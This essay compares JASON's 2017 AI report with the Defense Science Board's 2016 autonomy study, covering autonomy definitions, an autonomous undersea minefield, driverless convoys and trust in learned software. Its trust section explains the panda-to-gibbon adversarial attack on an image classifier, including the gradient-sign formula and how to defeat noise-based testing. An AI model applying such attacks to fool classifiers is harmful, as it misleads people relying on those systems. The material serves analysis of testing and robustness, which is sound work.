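# JASON's 2017 report on artificial intelligence and the Defense Science Board's 2016 study of autonomy compared

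## The two studies and what each meant by autonomy and general intelligence

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) and JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) are reports that outside advisers wrote for the US Department of Defense (DoD). Both deal with artificial intelligence (AI), loosely the ability of computers to do tasks that people do with their brains. The Board told the department to bring autonomous systems into service faster. JASON explained how the AI methods of the day worked and warned that software using them was hard to make reliable. It also advised the department to spend only modestly on research into machines with general, human-like intelligence.

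At the time, the Pentagon was promoting a "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to keep a military edge over rivals of nearly equal strength. Nuclear weapons had given the United States its first such edge, and precision-guided munitions its second. Officials hoped AI, working alongside soldiers and commanders, would provide the third.

### Two assignments

The Board was a federal advisory committee that independently advised the Secretary of Defense. In November 2014 the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics asked it to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that hindered wider operational use of autonomy. Nearly sixty people worked on the study, among them retired generals and admirals, people from Boeing and Lockheed, and staff of Google, Amazon and IBM. From February to July 2015 they heard from Pacific Command, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, several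 offices of DARPA (the department's advanced research agency) and companies such as Rolls-Royce Marine. The programmes they reviewed ranged from early research to systems already in the field. The group stopped gathering information in August 2015, but the department's security reviewers did not clear the text until 1 June 2016. The Board's chairman sent it to the under secretary on 10 June.

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the government. DARPA's forerunner started it in 1960 by bringing together 45 scientists and academics, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics*. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, managed it in 2017. The assistant secretary for research and engineering sponsored the AI study, and that office then sat under the same under secretary who had commissioned the Board's study. JASON's assignment was much narrower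 than the Board's, covering only unclassified "6.1" research, the Pentagon's budget category for basic research. JASON noted that nobody had briefed it on any DoD system in development. Its seventeen speakers, most of them academics, appeared on three days between 27 June and 6 July 2016.

The Board had seen the department's programmes and wanted more of them sooner, while JASON had spent three days discussing with researchers what the methods could and could not do. This explains much of the difference in tone between the two reports.

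JASON's report does not mention the Board's, even though the Board had finished less than three weeks before JASON's first briefing. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed both groups, and two of the Board's government advisers, Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory and Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research, also briefed JASON. But where the two reports disagree, neither group was responding to the other's argument.

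### What JASON meant by deep learning

Most of JASON's report is about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Each unit, called a neuron, takes in numbers x₁, x₂ … xₙ from the layer before it. It multiplies each by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and passes on a = f(z). The function f has to be non-linear because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

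Training begins with random weights. The software runs an example through the network and compares the output a with the correct answer y, using an error such as E = ½(y − a)². It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, by δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Back-propagation computes these derivatives layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After many passes through the data, the network gives good answers on the training examples and usually on new ones too. Its ability to recognise a face, for example, is spread over millions of weights rather than written down as a rule, which is the root of JASON's worry about reliability.

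All of this existed by the 1980s. According to JASON, a lack of large labelled data sets and of hardware fast enough to train on them held it back for more than twenty years. Once both were available, progress was quick. Google's error rate in recognising single spoken words fell from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015.

### Where each report draws the line around "autonomy"

The Board said that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to a system that may act within set boundaries. It called a system "automated" if it follows prescriptive rules and may not deviate from them. An autonomous system must "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, using what it knows of the world, itself and the situation. Systems that act only in software, such as planning tools and recommendation engines, have what the Board called "autonomy at rest", while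 robots and vehicles, which act in the physical world, have "autonomy in motion". The Board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

JASON thought the word "autonomy" was causing trouble because it conflates two very different things. One is freedom of will or action, which people have and an artificial general intelligence would have. The other is the "much more prosaic" ability to respond to sensor input by following a rule set, possibly a complex one, as in "automatic". Existing military systems had only this second kind of autonomy, and JASON insisted that they were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

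JASON lists the Samsung SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry for the demilitarised zone, among systems with some degree of autonomy. As JASON describes it, the sentry can challenge a person for a spoken password and fire rubber bullets or live ammunition if it does not recognise the right answer. By the Board's test, however, it looks automated rather than autonomous, because it applies a fixed rule and does not compose its own plan.

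Software for planning air operations also shows how the two studies' ideas of autonomy differ. The Board wanted a tool that could generate attack plans, allocate aircraft and keep replanning as the fighting went on. At the time, this work took 40 to 50 people about twelve hours for a large operation. The Board would clearly count such a tool as autonomous, since it chooses among courses of action. JASON's test is whether a system chooses its own goals, so its scheme would put the tool in the same class as the sentry, because a commander still supplies the goal.

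The Board's definition seems more useful for anyone who has to test or command these systems, since a machine that composes its own plan is harder to predict than one with a fixed rule. JASON's is better suited to public debate about killer robots, and JASON applied it there, warning that the phrase "autonomous weapons" might add to public confusion. The Board also worried about public opinion and recommended that officials anticipate cultural objections to autonomy. Neither definition fits deep learning well. A trained network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same output for the same input, so in one sense it permits no deviation, but nobody wrote its rules or can list them.

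### The question about general intelligence

JASON's title includes artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the sponsor had asked about it. According to the statement of work, robots and self-driving cars did reasonably well in structured settings but showed little robustness in the open, uncertain settings that matter most to the military. The statement concluded that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". Seven of the seventeen briefings had general or human-level intelligence in their titles.

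JASON used Wikipedia's definition of AGI as a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. It also described AGI as able to sustain long-term goals and intent. A machine could have that breadth of ability without having goals and intent of its own, but JASON mostly treated the two together, which affects how well its judgement has aged.

The sponsor asked JASON four questions. The first was whether the field had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress was still domain by domain. Another was whether there had been enough progress on reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain domains. JASON replied that deep learning worked in some partly known settings, most notably self-driving cars in cities, but that this progress had not come from creating elements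 of general intelligence. The other two questions concerned trust and verification.

JASON's main historical evidence was the game of Go. In 1997 *The New York Times* had written that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. JASON quoted the newspaper to disagree with it. Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, after the Board had stopped gathering evidence and before JASON began its study. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a massive search through possible moves and with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and seeing how they affect a score. JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition in either AlphaGo or the chess computer Deep Blue.

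JASON dealt with existential risk in the same spirit. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat. JASON wrote that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that the fears came from predictions about AGI, a small part of the field, and did not match the fastest-moving research. It also quoted the AI100 study, in which a Stanford-based panel of AI researchers had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. JASON might have weighed the other side more carefully. Its account of the January 2015 open letter on AI focused on the celebrity signatories, but Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, had also signed it, and both briefed JASON.

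The dangers in the Board's summary are more familiar military ones, above all autonomous systems in the hands of adversaries. The Board wrote little about AGI. It thought valuable systems of limited scope could be built without solving the problem of general intelligence, and it listed general-purpose reasoning, judgement and the ability to define goals among capabilities that "may be available long term". JASON took much the same practical position. It recommended a "modest" AGI portfolio, without naming a sum, and thought using AI to augment people was far more promising.

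JASON's report conceded that there was no "clear, bright line" between what machines could already do and what might seem to need general intelligence. Its example was a street photograph of a person playing the accordion with others nearby. Computer vision in 2016 could pick out the people, estimate their poses and recognise that one of them was playing an instrument. It could not answer, or even discuss, whether a particular bystander would put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON thought a future data set covering enough of human activity might let a deep learning system discuss the question plausibly.

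### How the AGI judgement has held up

That concession was the best forecast in the report. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can discuss a photograph like this one, write software, translate and prove theorems. JASON also described the method behind it, as a technical detail in a short passage on networks for language. One can train a network by feeding it sentences a word at a time, with the next word as the desired output, and then use what it has learned to translate or to answer questions. The next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Elsewhere JASON called the lack of labelled data perhaps the biggest obstacle to deep learning, but it did not connect the two points.

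JASON's report also did not extrapolate from its own figures on scale. It reported that accuracy improved with larger networks and larger training sets, and that hardware limited both. In 2016 training a network could take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times JASON's upper figure. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a better network design for language, in June 2017, five months after JASON's report, so JASON could hardly have allowed for it.

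It helps to separate what JASON said about 2016 from what it expected.

| JASON's statement | Kind | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There are no present signs of a revolution in AGI | Description | Defensible then, out of date now |
| AI advances domain by domain | Description | No longer true of the leading models |
| Machines cannot discuss the tip-bag question | Description | No longer true |
| A large enough data set might change that | Forecast | Right |
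| AI successes will keep shifting the boundary with AGI | Forecast | Right |
| The breakout technologies may affect AGI only modestly | Forecast | Wrong |
| Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals are unlikely in the near future (quoted from AI100) | Forecast | Unsettled: AI agents now pursue long tasks, but people usually assign them |

The remark about existential fears has aged worst, at least as a report of expert opinion. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on back-propagation that JASON's technical chapter explains; Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote one of the two textbooks on which that chapter draws; and Russell. Yann LeCun, another pioneer whom JASON cites, has continued to reject such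 fears. Who is right remains open, but "uninformed" is the wrong word for a disagreement among experts.

JASON's spending advice has held up better than the reasoning behind it. As a research field in 2016, AGI largely meant symbolic reasoning and designs modelled on human cognition, and JASON judged that neither was about to advance rapidly. General-purpose models came instead from companies that scaled up deep learning, which JASON did want the department to fund and follow. A large AGI programme in 2017 would probably have backed the wrong methods. JASON's judgement did more harm by giving officials a reason to stop paying attention to AGI than by limiting what the department spent on it.

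In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its tasks include analysing which technologies could lead to AGI, and drawing up policy for adopting systems more advanced than today's and managing their risks. This is consistent with part of JASON's report, which called the military importance of AGI self-evident, provided that AGI "were to advance significantly".

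### The two bodies in 2026

In April 2019, two years after JASON's report, the Pentagon ended the group's contract, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency then moved to take over the contract, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to keep an arrangement with JASON, which the Federation interpreted as a rejection of the attempt to let the arrangement lapse.

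MITRE still manages JASON under an order worth up to $7.0 million that runs from March 2026 to 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that collects federal contract data. The longer-term arrangement is less clear. Defense Daily's *Contract Award MITRE Corp McLean Virginia* gave 30 September 2026 as the expected end of the parent contract, under which the Pentagon placed the order. In a May 2026 notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the Pentagon gave the end date as 27 August and asked for organisations interested in managing the group of about 70 scholars. The current order probably outlasts the parent contract.

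The Defense Science Board no longer exists under that name. On 29 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board, according to the War Department (2026), as the DoD has also been called since September 2025. Under its *Charter*, the new board is still tasked with giving independent advice. It scheduled a closed meeting on missile-test facilities at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for 12 to 14 May 2026 (Federal Register, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026), and another closed meeting for July.

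## Autonomy in military systems: undersea mines and driverless trucks

Broadly, the Defense Science Board focused on where autonomy would be useful, while JASON focused on how hard it would be to achieve. The Board backed its advice with ten demonstration projects, including one weapon, a minefield of autonomous undersea vehicles. JASON proposed no weapon. Its most detailed example of autonomy in use is a convoy of trucks, which it used to explain why such systems take so long to get right.

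### Where autonomy pays

The Board's co-chairs named six conditions under which autonomy can be worthwhile: decisions must be very fast, the volume or variety of data is too great for people to handle, communications are intermittent, many units must act together in complicated ways, the mission is dangerous, and the mission demands more endurance than a crew has. Cyber defence, for example, needs fast decisions because an attack can be over before a person has understood it. The Board chose its projects to cover this range of benefits. It did not score supply trucks against the list, but a rough attempt to do so shows that the list is incomplete.

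| Condition | Undersea minefield | Supply convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast decisions | Some benefit | Little: people drive well enough |
| Large or varied data | Telling warships from fishing boats | Traffic, pedestrians, obstacles |
| Intermittent communications | Severe under water | Mainly where an enemy jams signals |
| Complex coordination | Many vehicles covering one area | Many trucks keeping together |
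| Danger | No crew in hostile waters | Fewer drivers exposed to ambush |
| Endurance | Long waits | Long hauls |

The conditions cover only benefits, and by that measure the convoy looks almost as good a candidate as the minefield. They do not measure how often a system will meet something its designers did not expect, which probably happens far more often on a road than at sea.

### The minefield

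In Recommendation 18 the Board asked the Navy and DARPA to run an experiment that would "create a minefield of autonomous lethal UUVs" (unmanned undersea vehicles). A very large vehicle would travel to an area by itself and release smaller armed ones, which would wait there for enemy ships. The Board put the cost at $60 million over three years. The experiment would run in phases, starting with surface craft, and would use simulated explosives.

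The Board thought the United States had a limited ability to lay mines offensively. It also worried that the Navy depended on a few very expensive nuclear submarines while possible adversaries were building quieter submarines and better sensors. Mobile mines would let the United States close a harbour or a strait without risking a crew. The technology seemed within reach because oil exploration firms and ocean scientists were already ahead of the Navy in using cheap autonomous vehicles. In its introduction, the Board goes further and imagines a blockade by smart mines that can tell fishing vessels from warships.

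The Board's recommendation includes little detail on human control. People would choose the area and signal when the field should become active, and the large vehicle could relay messages for "limited minefield control". After that, the small vehicles would recognise and attack ships themselves. The Board wrote of attacks "upon target verification" but did not specify who or what would verify the targets.

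The Defense Science Board required more human control in two neighbouring projects than in its undersea minefield. When a vehicle cleared enemy mines, a remote operator would confirm what it had found and keep control over destroying it. Drones supporting ground troops could do most of their work out of contact but would need communications whenever lethal force was involved. The Board did not explain why the minefield was different. The likely reason is that radio barely penetrates seawater, and the Board treated underwater command and control as something the experiment still had to demonstrate. Poor communications were one of the Board's reasons for wanting autonomy, but they also make it harder to call the weapon off.

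### What the Pentagon's policy allowed

The policy that governs such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). As the Board explained it, the directive distinguishes three classes of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only specific targets that a human operator has selected and authorised.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon can attack by itself, but a person can intervene and stop it, with an exception for time-critical attacks on platforms or installations.
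- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets with no further human intervention.

The Board stressed that the directive does not ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive subjects them to a much more rigorous review and requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Board described the first two classes as having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", but this was its own interpretation. The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

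Under these definitions, the minefield would be an autonomous weapon, or perhaps a supervised one if the relayed messages could reliably stop an attack. However, the directive exempts mines. The Board called its small vehicles "modular torpedoes" but also wrote that they would serve as intelligent mines, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the special review applied. Recommendation 18 does not settle this question, which is a gap in a proposal for a lethal system.

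The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles, a flowchart of the review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition of an autonomous weapon had not changed, and called for transparent reviews, limited use of waivers and an international treaty. The Board's reading of the policy therefore still applies to the new version.

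*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

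The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the review process and the human-judgement rule into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's requirements for these weapons include human supervision, a means of intervening or ending an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If such rules applied to mobile mines, the Board's design would be hard to reconcile with them, because no one can supervise or stop a vehicle that is out of contact.

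### JASON's examples and its quarrel with the vocabulary

JASON treated military autonomy as something that already existed. Besides the Korean robot sentry, it listed the US Navy's X-47B, a test aircraft the size of a strike fighter that could operate from a carrier and refuel itself in the air, and the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned trimaran from a DARPA programme for tracking quiet submarines. JASON expressed no view on whether the Pentagon should build more of these. Its six recommendations concern research, data, hardware and engineering. Officials had told JASON that autonomous weapons were part of the Third Offset Strategy, and JASON commented that ordinary AI research would supply the technology without any advance in AGI.

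In 2018 the Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with almost nobody aboard. The Navy's successor to the X-47B is the MQ-25, which is mainly a tanker.

JASON's complaint that the term "autonomous weapons" confuses the public has held up well. In 2026 Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also said that the term "has no settled meaning". One of its examples is the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still decides whether to attack. How the drone is classed therefore depends on its orders. This fits the Board's idea of autonomy as a delegated decision better than JASON's distinction between machines that set their own goals and machines that do not. JASON's distinction would not clear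 up the confusion it identified.

Clearer wording would not settle every case either. Under the current directive, according to Just Security, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla. It is unclear how narrowly the operator must define the group. Unlike a commander who sends weapons after a known flotilla, one who activates a minefield chooses a place and a type of ship without knowing which vessel will come.

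Most military uses of autonomy are non-lethal, and the Board feared that alarm over "fully autonomous" weapons would spread to these uses once people dropped the qualifier. The Pentagon has nonetheless used the word "autonomous" in the name of a proposed twelfth combatant command, which the secretary announced on 30 September 2026, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A memo issued two months later set near-term deadlines for the proposal, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

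The directive's definitions focus on the weapon that delivers the force. CSIS has since argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Board would call this software autonomy at rest.

### What the Navy built

The Navy later bought a very large undersea vehicle, the Orca, whose first intended missions included laying mines. In 2019 the Navy ordered five from Boeing, which based the design on a vehicle it had developed with its own money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2022 that the effort was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first Orca in December 2023.

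The Board came closer to predicting what happened with undersea systems. It identified a kind of vehicle and a mission that the Navy then pursued, whereas JASON made no forecast about them. But the Board probably underestimated the engineering. Its $60 million was for a three-year experiment with a leased vehicle, so it cannot be compared directly with the price of the Orca programme. Still, the Board wrote as if the large vehicle was nearly ready and the main task was to show what it could do. The Navy waited more than four years after placing its order for the first one to be delivered. JASON expected this sort of trouble in turning a promising technology into a dependable machine.

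### The convoy

JASON wrote that driverless tactical vehicles would be a boon for combat support or carrying supplies, but that they would take "at least a decade of challenging work". Civilian driverless cars had spent millions of hours on the road and were only then becoming acceptable in benign conditions. The army might accept somewhat lower safety standards, but it would probably need the vehicles to do more.

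The road itself is part of the difficulty. A car with a map can follow lane markings until snow covers them or it reaches recent construction, where it has to work out which markings are old. Everything else that moves is a bigger difficulty. JASON mentioned pedestrians, careless children and windblown garbage cans. Engineers can find an answer to any one of these, but slightly unusual situations are very numerous, and the vehicle has to handle all of them.

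JASON thought some form of driver assistance was more likely than full autonomy, and that this might be good enough for the military. It imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver. The trucks behind use that driver's plans and shared data from every truck's sensors. This would work on a highway, but a traffic light might change when only half the convoy has gone through, or the whole line might have to reverse because the driver made a mistake. A truck might also get a flat tyre, or the convoy might need fuel. Drivers deal with such problems so routinely that a designer could easily forget to plan for them.

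JASON called this the 80/20 issue. Meeting 80% of a need is a good start and is sometimes enough for a company, but many military uses need the remaining 20% as well. The army gains most from a driverless convoy by leaving the other drivers behind, which it cannot do if somebody has to be there to change a tyre. Small failure rates also add up. If each of ten driverless trucks completes 99% of its trips without help, and their failures are independent, the convoy needs a person on about one trip in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

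The Board similarly argued in general terms that a business can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people, but that in contested territory there may be no people available to take over.

### The forecasts and the roads

JASON's executive summary is much more optimistic, describing self-driving vehicles as "now limited less by technology than by policy". This is difficult to reconcile with its account of the convoy. The summary is about civilian cars and the convoy is military, but JASON's evidence for the decade of work came from civilian experience.

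The Board repeated a Boston Consulting Group forecast that vehicles able to drive themselves only in limited circumstances, such as on freeways and in traffic jams in good weather, would start to go on sale in 2016 and might be common a year later. The forecast was roughly right if driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot counts, but years too early if the driver must be free to stop watching the road. Mercedes-Benz began selling a system of that kind for slow motorway traffic in Germany in 2022. A table in the Board's report was more cautious, placing obstacle avoidance in the near term and listing navigation in "dense, dynamic domains" as something that might come in the long term.

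Later events went against JASON's remark about policy. Florida changed its law in 2016 to let autonomous vehicles run with nobody inside, and Arizona explicitly allowed them in March 2018. Yet Waymo, the driverless-car company that began at Google, did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. If rules had been the main obstacle, driverless cars should have spread through the permissive states much sooner. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, the kind of slightly unusual situation that JASON had described.

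By early 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and had begun to use freeways in some of these cities. Waymo still relies on people for part of the last 20%. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of its cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and cars stopped in the road. Driverless freight has developed more slowly. Aurora started running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

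The Army tried a convoy much like JASON's in its Leader-Follower project, in which soldiers drove the first cargo truck and unmanned trucks followed. It did not take the system into full production, and from 2022 it looked for commercial self-driving kits for the same kind of truck. At the end of 2025 it was still working with prototypes. JASON's decade ends in January 2027, so its forecast of "at least a decade" looks about right, and it came closer than the Board on military trucks. On civilian cars, the most accurate forecasts were the cautious ones deeper in each report, in JASON's discussion of trucks and the Board's table of capabilities.

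## Trust in software that learns

Both studies treated trust as an obstacle to using AI in the field. JASON mainly doubted that engineers could make neural networks dependable. The Defense Science Board also worried that people would rely on autonomous systems too much or too little. JASON's example of a mislabelled picture of a panda is relevant to both concerns, because neither the network's usual accuracy nor its stated confidence gives any warning of the mistake.

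### The panda and the gibbon

The network labels the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labels a second image, a pattern that looks like noise to a person, "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. When researchers multiply the pattern by 0.007 and add it to the photograph, a person sees no difference, but the network labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and computed the change to the picture as

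η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The attack adjusts the image to raise this error and, unlike training, leaves the weights unchanged. Back-propagation computes how the error changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which to move each value, and ε sets how far it moves. With ε at 0.007, each value moves by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

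Such tiny changes matter because they add up. If an attack changes each of a unit's n inputs by ε, and the unit's weights have an average size of m, it can shift the weighted sum by εmn. A colour image of 1000 by 1000 pixels has 3 million input values. With ε = 0.007 and weights averaging 0.001 in size, the sum would move by 0.007 × 0.001 × 3,000,000 = 21, although no single value had changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like these simple sums for the attack to work on them too.

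JASON got two details wrong. It described the pattern as the most direct route from the panda region to the gibbon region, but the formula only pushes the picture away from "panda", and the result happened to be "gibbon". JASON also concluded that there will always be misclassified "pockets", whereas Goodfellow and colleagues found that the wrong answers occupy broad, continuous regions. This makes the problem worse than JASON suggested, because an attacker does not have to find a small pocket. A picture that fools one network also often fools others with different designs and training data, so an enemy might be able to prepare an attack without a copy of the Pentagon's software.

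The panda example is, however, weak evidence about how often a network will fail when nobody is attacking it. Goodfellow and colleagues described such inputs as unlikely to occur naturally. JASON worried about both reliability and "attackability", and the example mostly supports the second concern.

### Why JASON thought the "ilities" might stay hard

JASON uses "ilities" to mean engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack. JASON thought the code that runs a network could meet professional standards if programmers committed to doing so. The network's millions of weights are more of a problem, because their values depend on the training method, the training data and the order in which the software processed it. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and probably give different results on unusual inputs.

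Testers cannot try every input either. If each of the 3 million values in an image has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Nobody can test ordinary software on every input, but an engineer can read its code and work out what it will do in an untested case. JASON thought the number of coefficients made this impossible for a neural network, and called the network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable". That is too strong as a permanent verdict, because researchers have since proved for some networks that no change below a certain size can alter the label on a given picture. But these guarantees cover only small changes to particular pictures, and a camera in a war might encounter much larger changes and entirely different scenes.

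JASON judged the maturity of AI engineering using a scale from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who had asked in 1990 whether software engineering was really engineering. In Shaw's account, a field starts as a craft practised by virtuosos and talented amateurs. It reaches a commercial stage when skilled workers make products using procedures known from experience to work. It becomes professional engineering once it has a supporting science, educated professionals and quantitative analysis. Compiler writing, for example, had gone from an art to rigorous engineering (compilers translate programmers' code into machine instructions). JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and wanted the department to help it advance, but warned that the nature of the networks might make the step to professional engineering intrinsically difficult.

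The sponsor had also asked JASON whether cognitive neuroscientists understood social cognition well enough for designers to build interfaces that "engender trust in the users". JASON answered only "No." It saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals and plans, but referred readers back to the "ilities". The sponsor also asked whether anyone could verify and validate AI agents well enough to ensure that they do what people want. JASON replied that verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and its users' needs, were "at present, immature".

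The bare "No" is less informative than it looks because the question was about neuroscience. Companies have since built chatbots that many people readily rely on, without waiting for a science of social cognition. It now seems easier to get people to trust a machine than to make the machine trustworthy.

### The Board's barriers

For the Board, trust was the central issue in adopting autonomy. It wanted designers to make systems trustworthy, and it also wanted people to be able to judge, once a system was in use, how far to rely on it. Over-trust and under-trust would both lead people to misuse it. A commander might send an over-trusted system on a mission it cannot handle, or leave a good one unused. The Board identified six barriers to trust:

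- Machines may sense and reason very differently from people.
- A machine may not detect a fault in itself, or notice that it is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed.
- People may be unable to observe, predict, direct or audit what it does.
- People and machines may have different goals without knowing it. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to stay on the landing path while the flight computer was abandoning the landing.
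- Interfaces such as a mouse and pointer can be too slow in an emergency.
- Systems that learn outgrow the tests they originally passed.

The Board used "observability" to mean that people can see the information they need about a system's current state. Predictability means that they have some indication of what it will do next, and directability means that they can correct or stop it. Auditability means that the system keeps an understandable record, one that cannot be altered, of the reasoning behind its actions.

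The panda example fails several of these requirements. The network does not use the features a person would use, and its high confidence hides its inability to classify the image reliably. A complete record of its calculations would contain millions of numbers and still not explain "gibbon" in terms an operator could use. An operator who saw only the label and the 99.3% confidence could easily over-trust it. Similar errors were common in another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, where a network that read handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

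The Board worried most about testing software that keeps changing as people use it. It suggested, among other things, giving operators a machine's training history, similar to a soldier's service record. But the panda network failed while its weights were fixed. JASON's explanation fits this case better, since a network may be too complicated to verify even if it learns nothing after testing.

### What the remedies would do about the panda

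The Board wanted testing to begin early and continue for as long as a system was in service. Simulators would generate thousands of cases, and testers would check the extreme ones in the real world. Red teams would attack the system at every stage, as an enemy would. The Board asked the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to develop new ways to test software that learns. It suggested practising on logistics, where experts can easily judge a supply plan.

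The Board also proposed adding a second processor that would simulate each incoming command before a robot carried it out and check the outcome against rules. The Aegis combat system already had an additional processor, which let operators see the effect of a new function before it became part of the working system. JASON made a similar but more general suggestion, to make the neural network one component of a larger system in which other parts had supervisory roles.

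JASON wanted testers to "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior". It also thought requirements should include error rates, but noted that some errors are much worse than others. Calling a panda a gibbon harms nobody, but a mobile mine that mistook a fishing boat for a warship could kill the crew.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Likely effect on a panda-type failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of random simulated cases | Board | Would probably miss it |
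| Red teams, or tests beyond expected conditions | Both | Would find it if testers compute the attack |
| A supervisor that checks commands | Board; JASON in general terms | Stops forbidden actions, but not a permitted action based on a wrong label |
| Reality checks on sensor inputs | Board | Help unless the attacker can fool the checks too |
| Frequent retraining or upgrades | Both | Can reduce the errors, but does not eliminate them |
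| A permanent record of decisions | Board | Helps investigators afterwards |

Random simulation measures ordinary reliability well. If a system passes 3,000 random cases without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this applies only to cases drawn in the same way, and an enemy will choose cases to its own advantage. Random noise does not expose the weaknesses an enemy could exploit, because its effects mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on images with random noise, it still mislabelled 86.2% of images altered to fool it. Training on images altered in this way instead cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining wrong answers had an average confidence of 81.4%.

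Retraining depends on how the Pentagon buys software. In automatic target recognition, engineers once had to measure models of each target and code the data by hand. With machine learning they can retrain the software on new pictures, and JASON wanted systems that could use this ability. It found that most AI models need at least periodic retraining and that the procurement process would have to allow for this.

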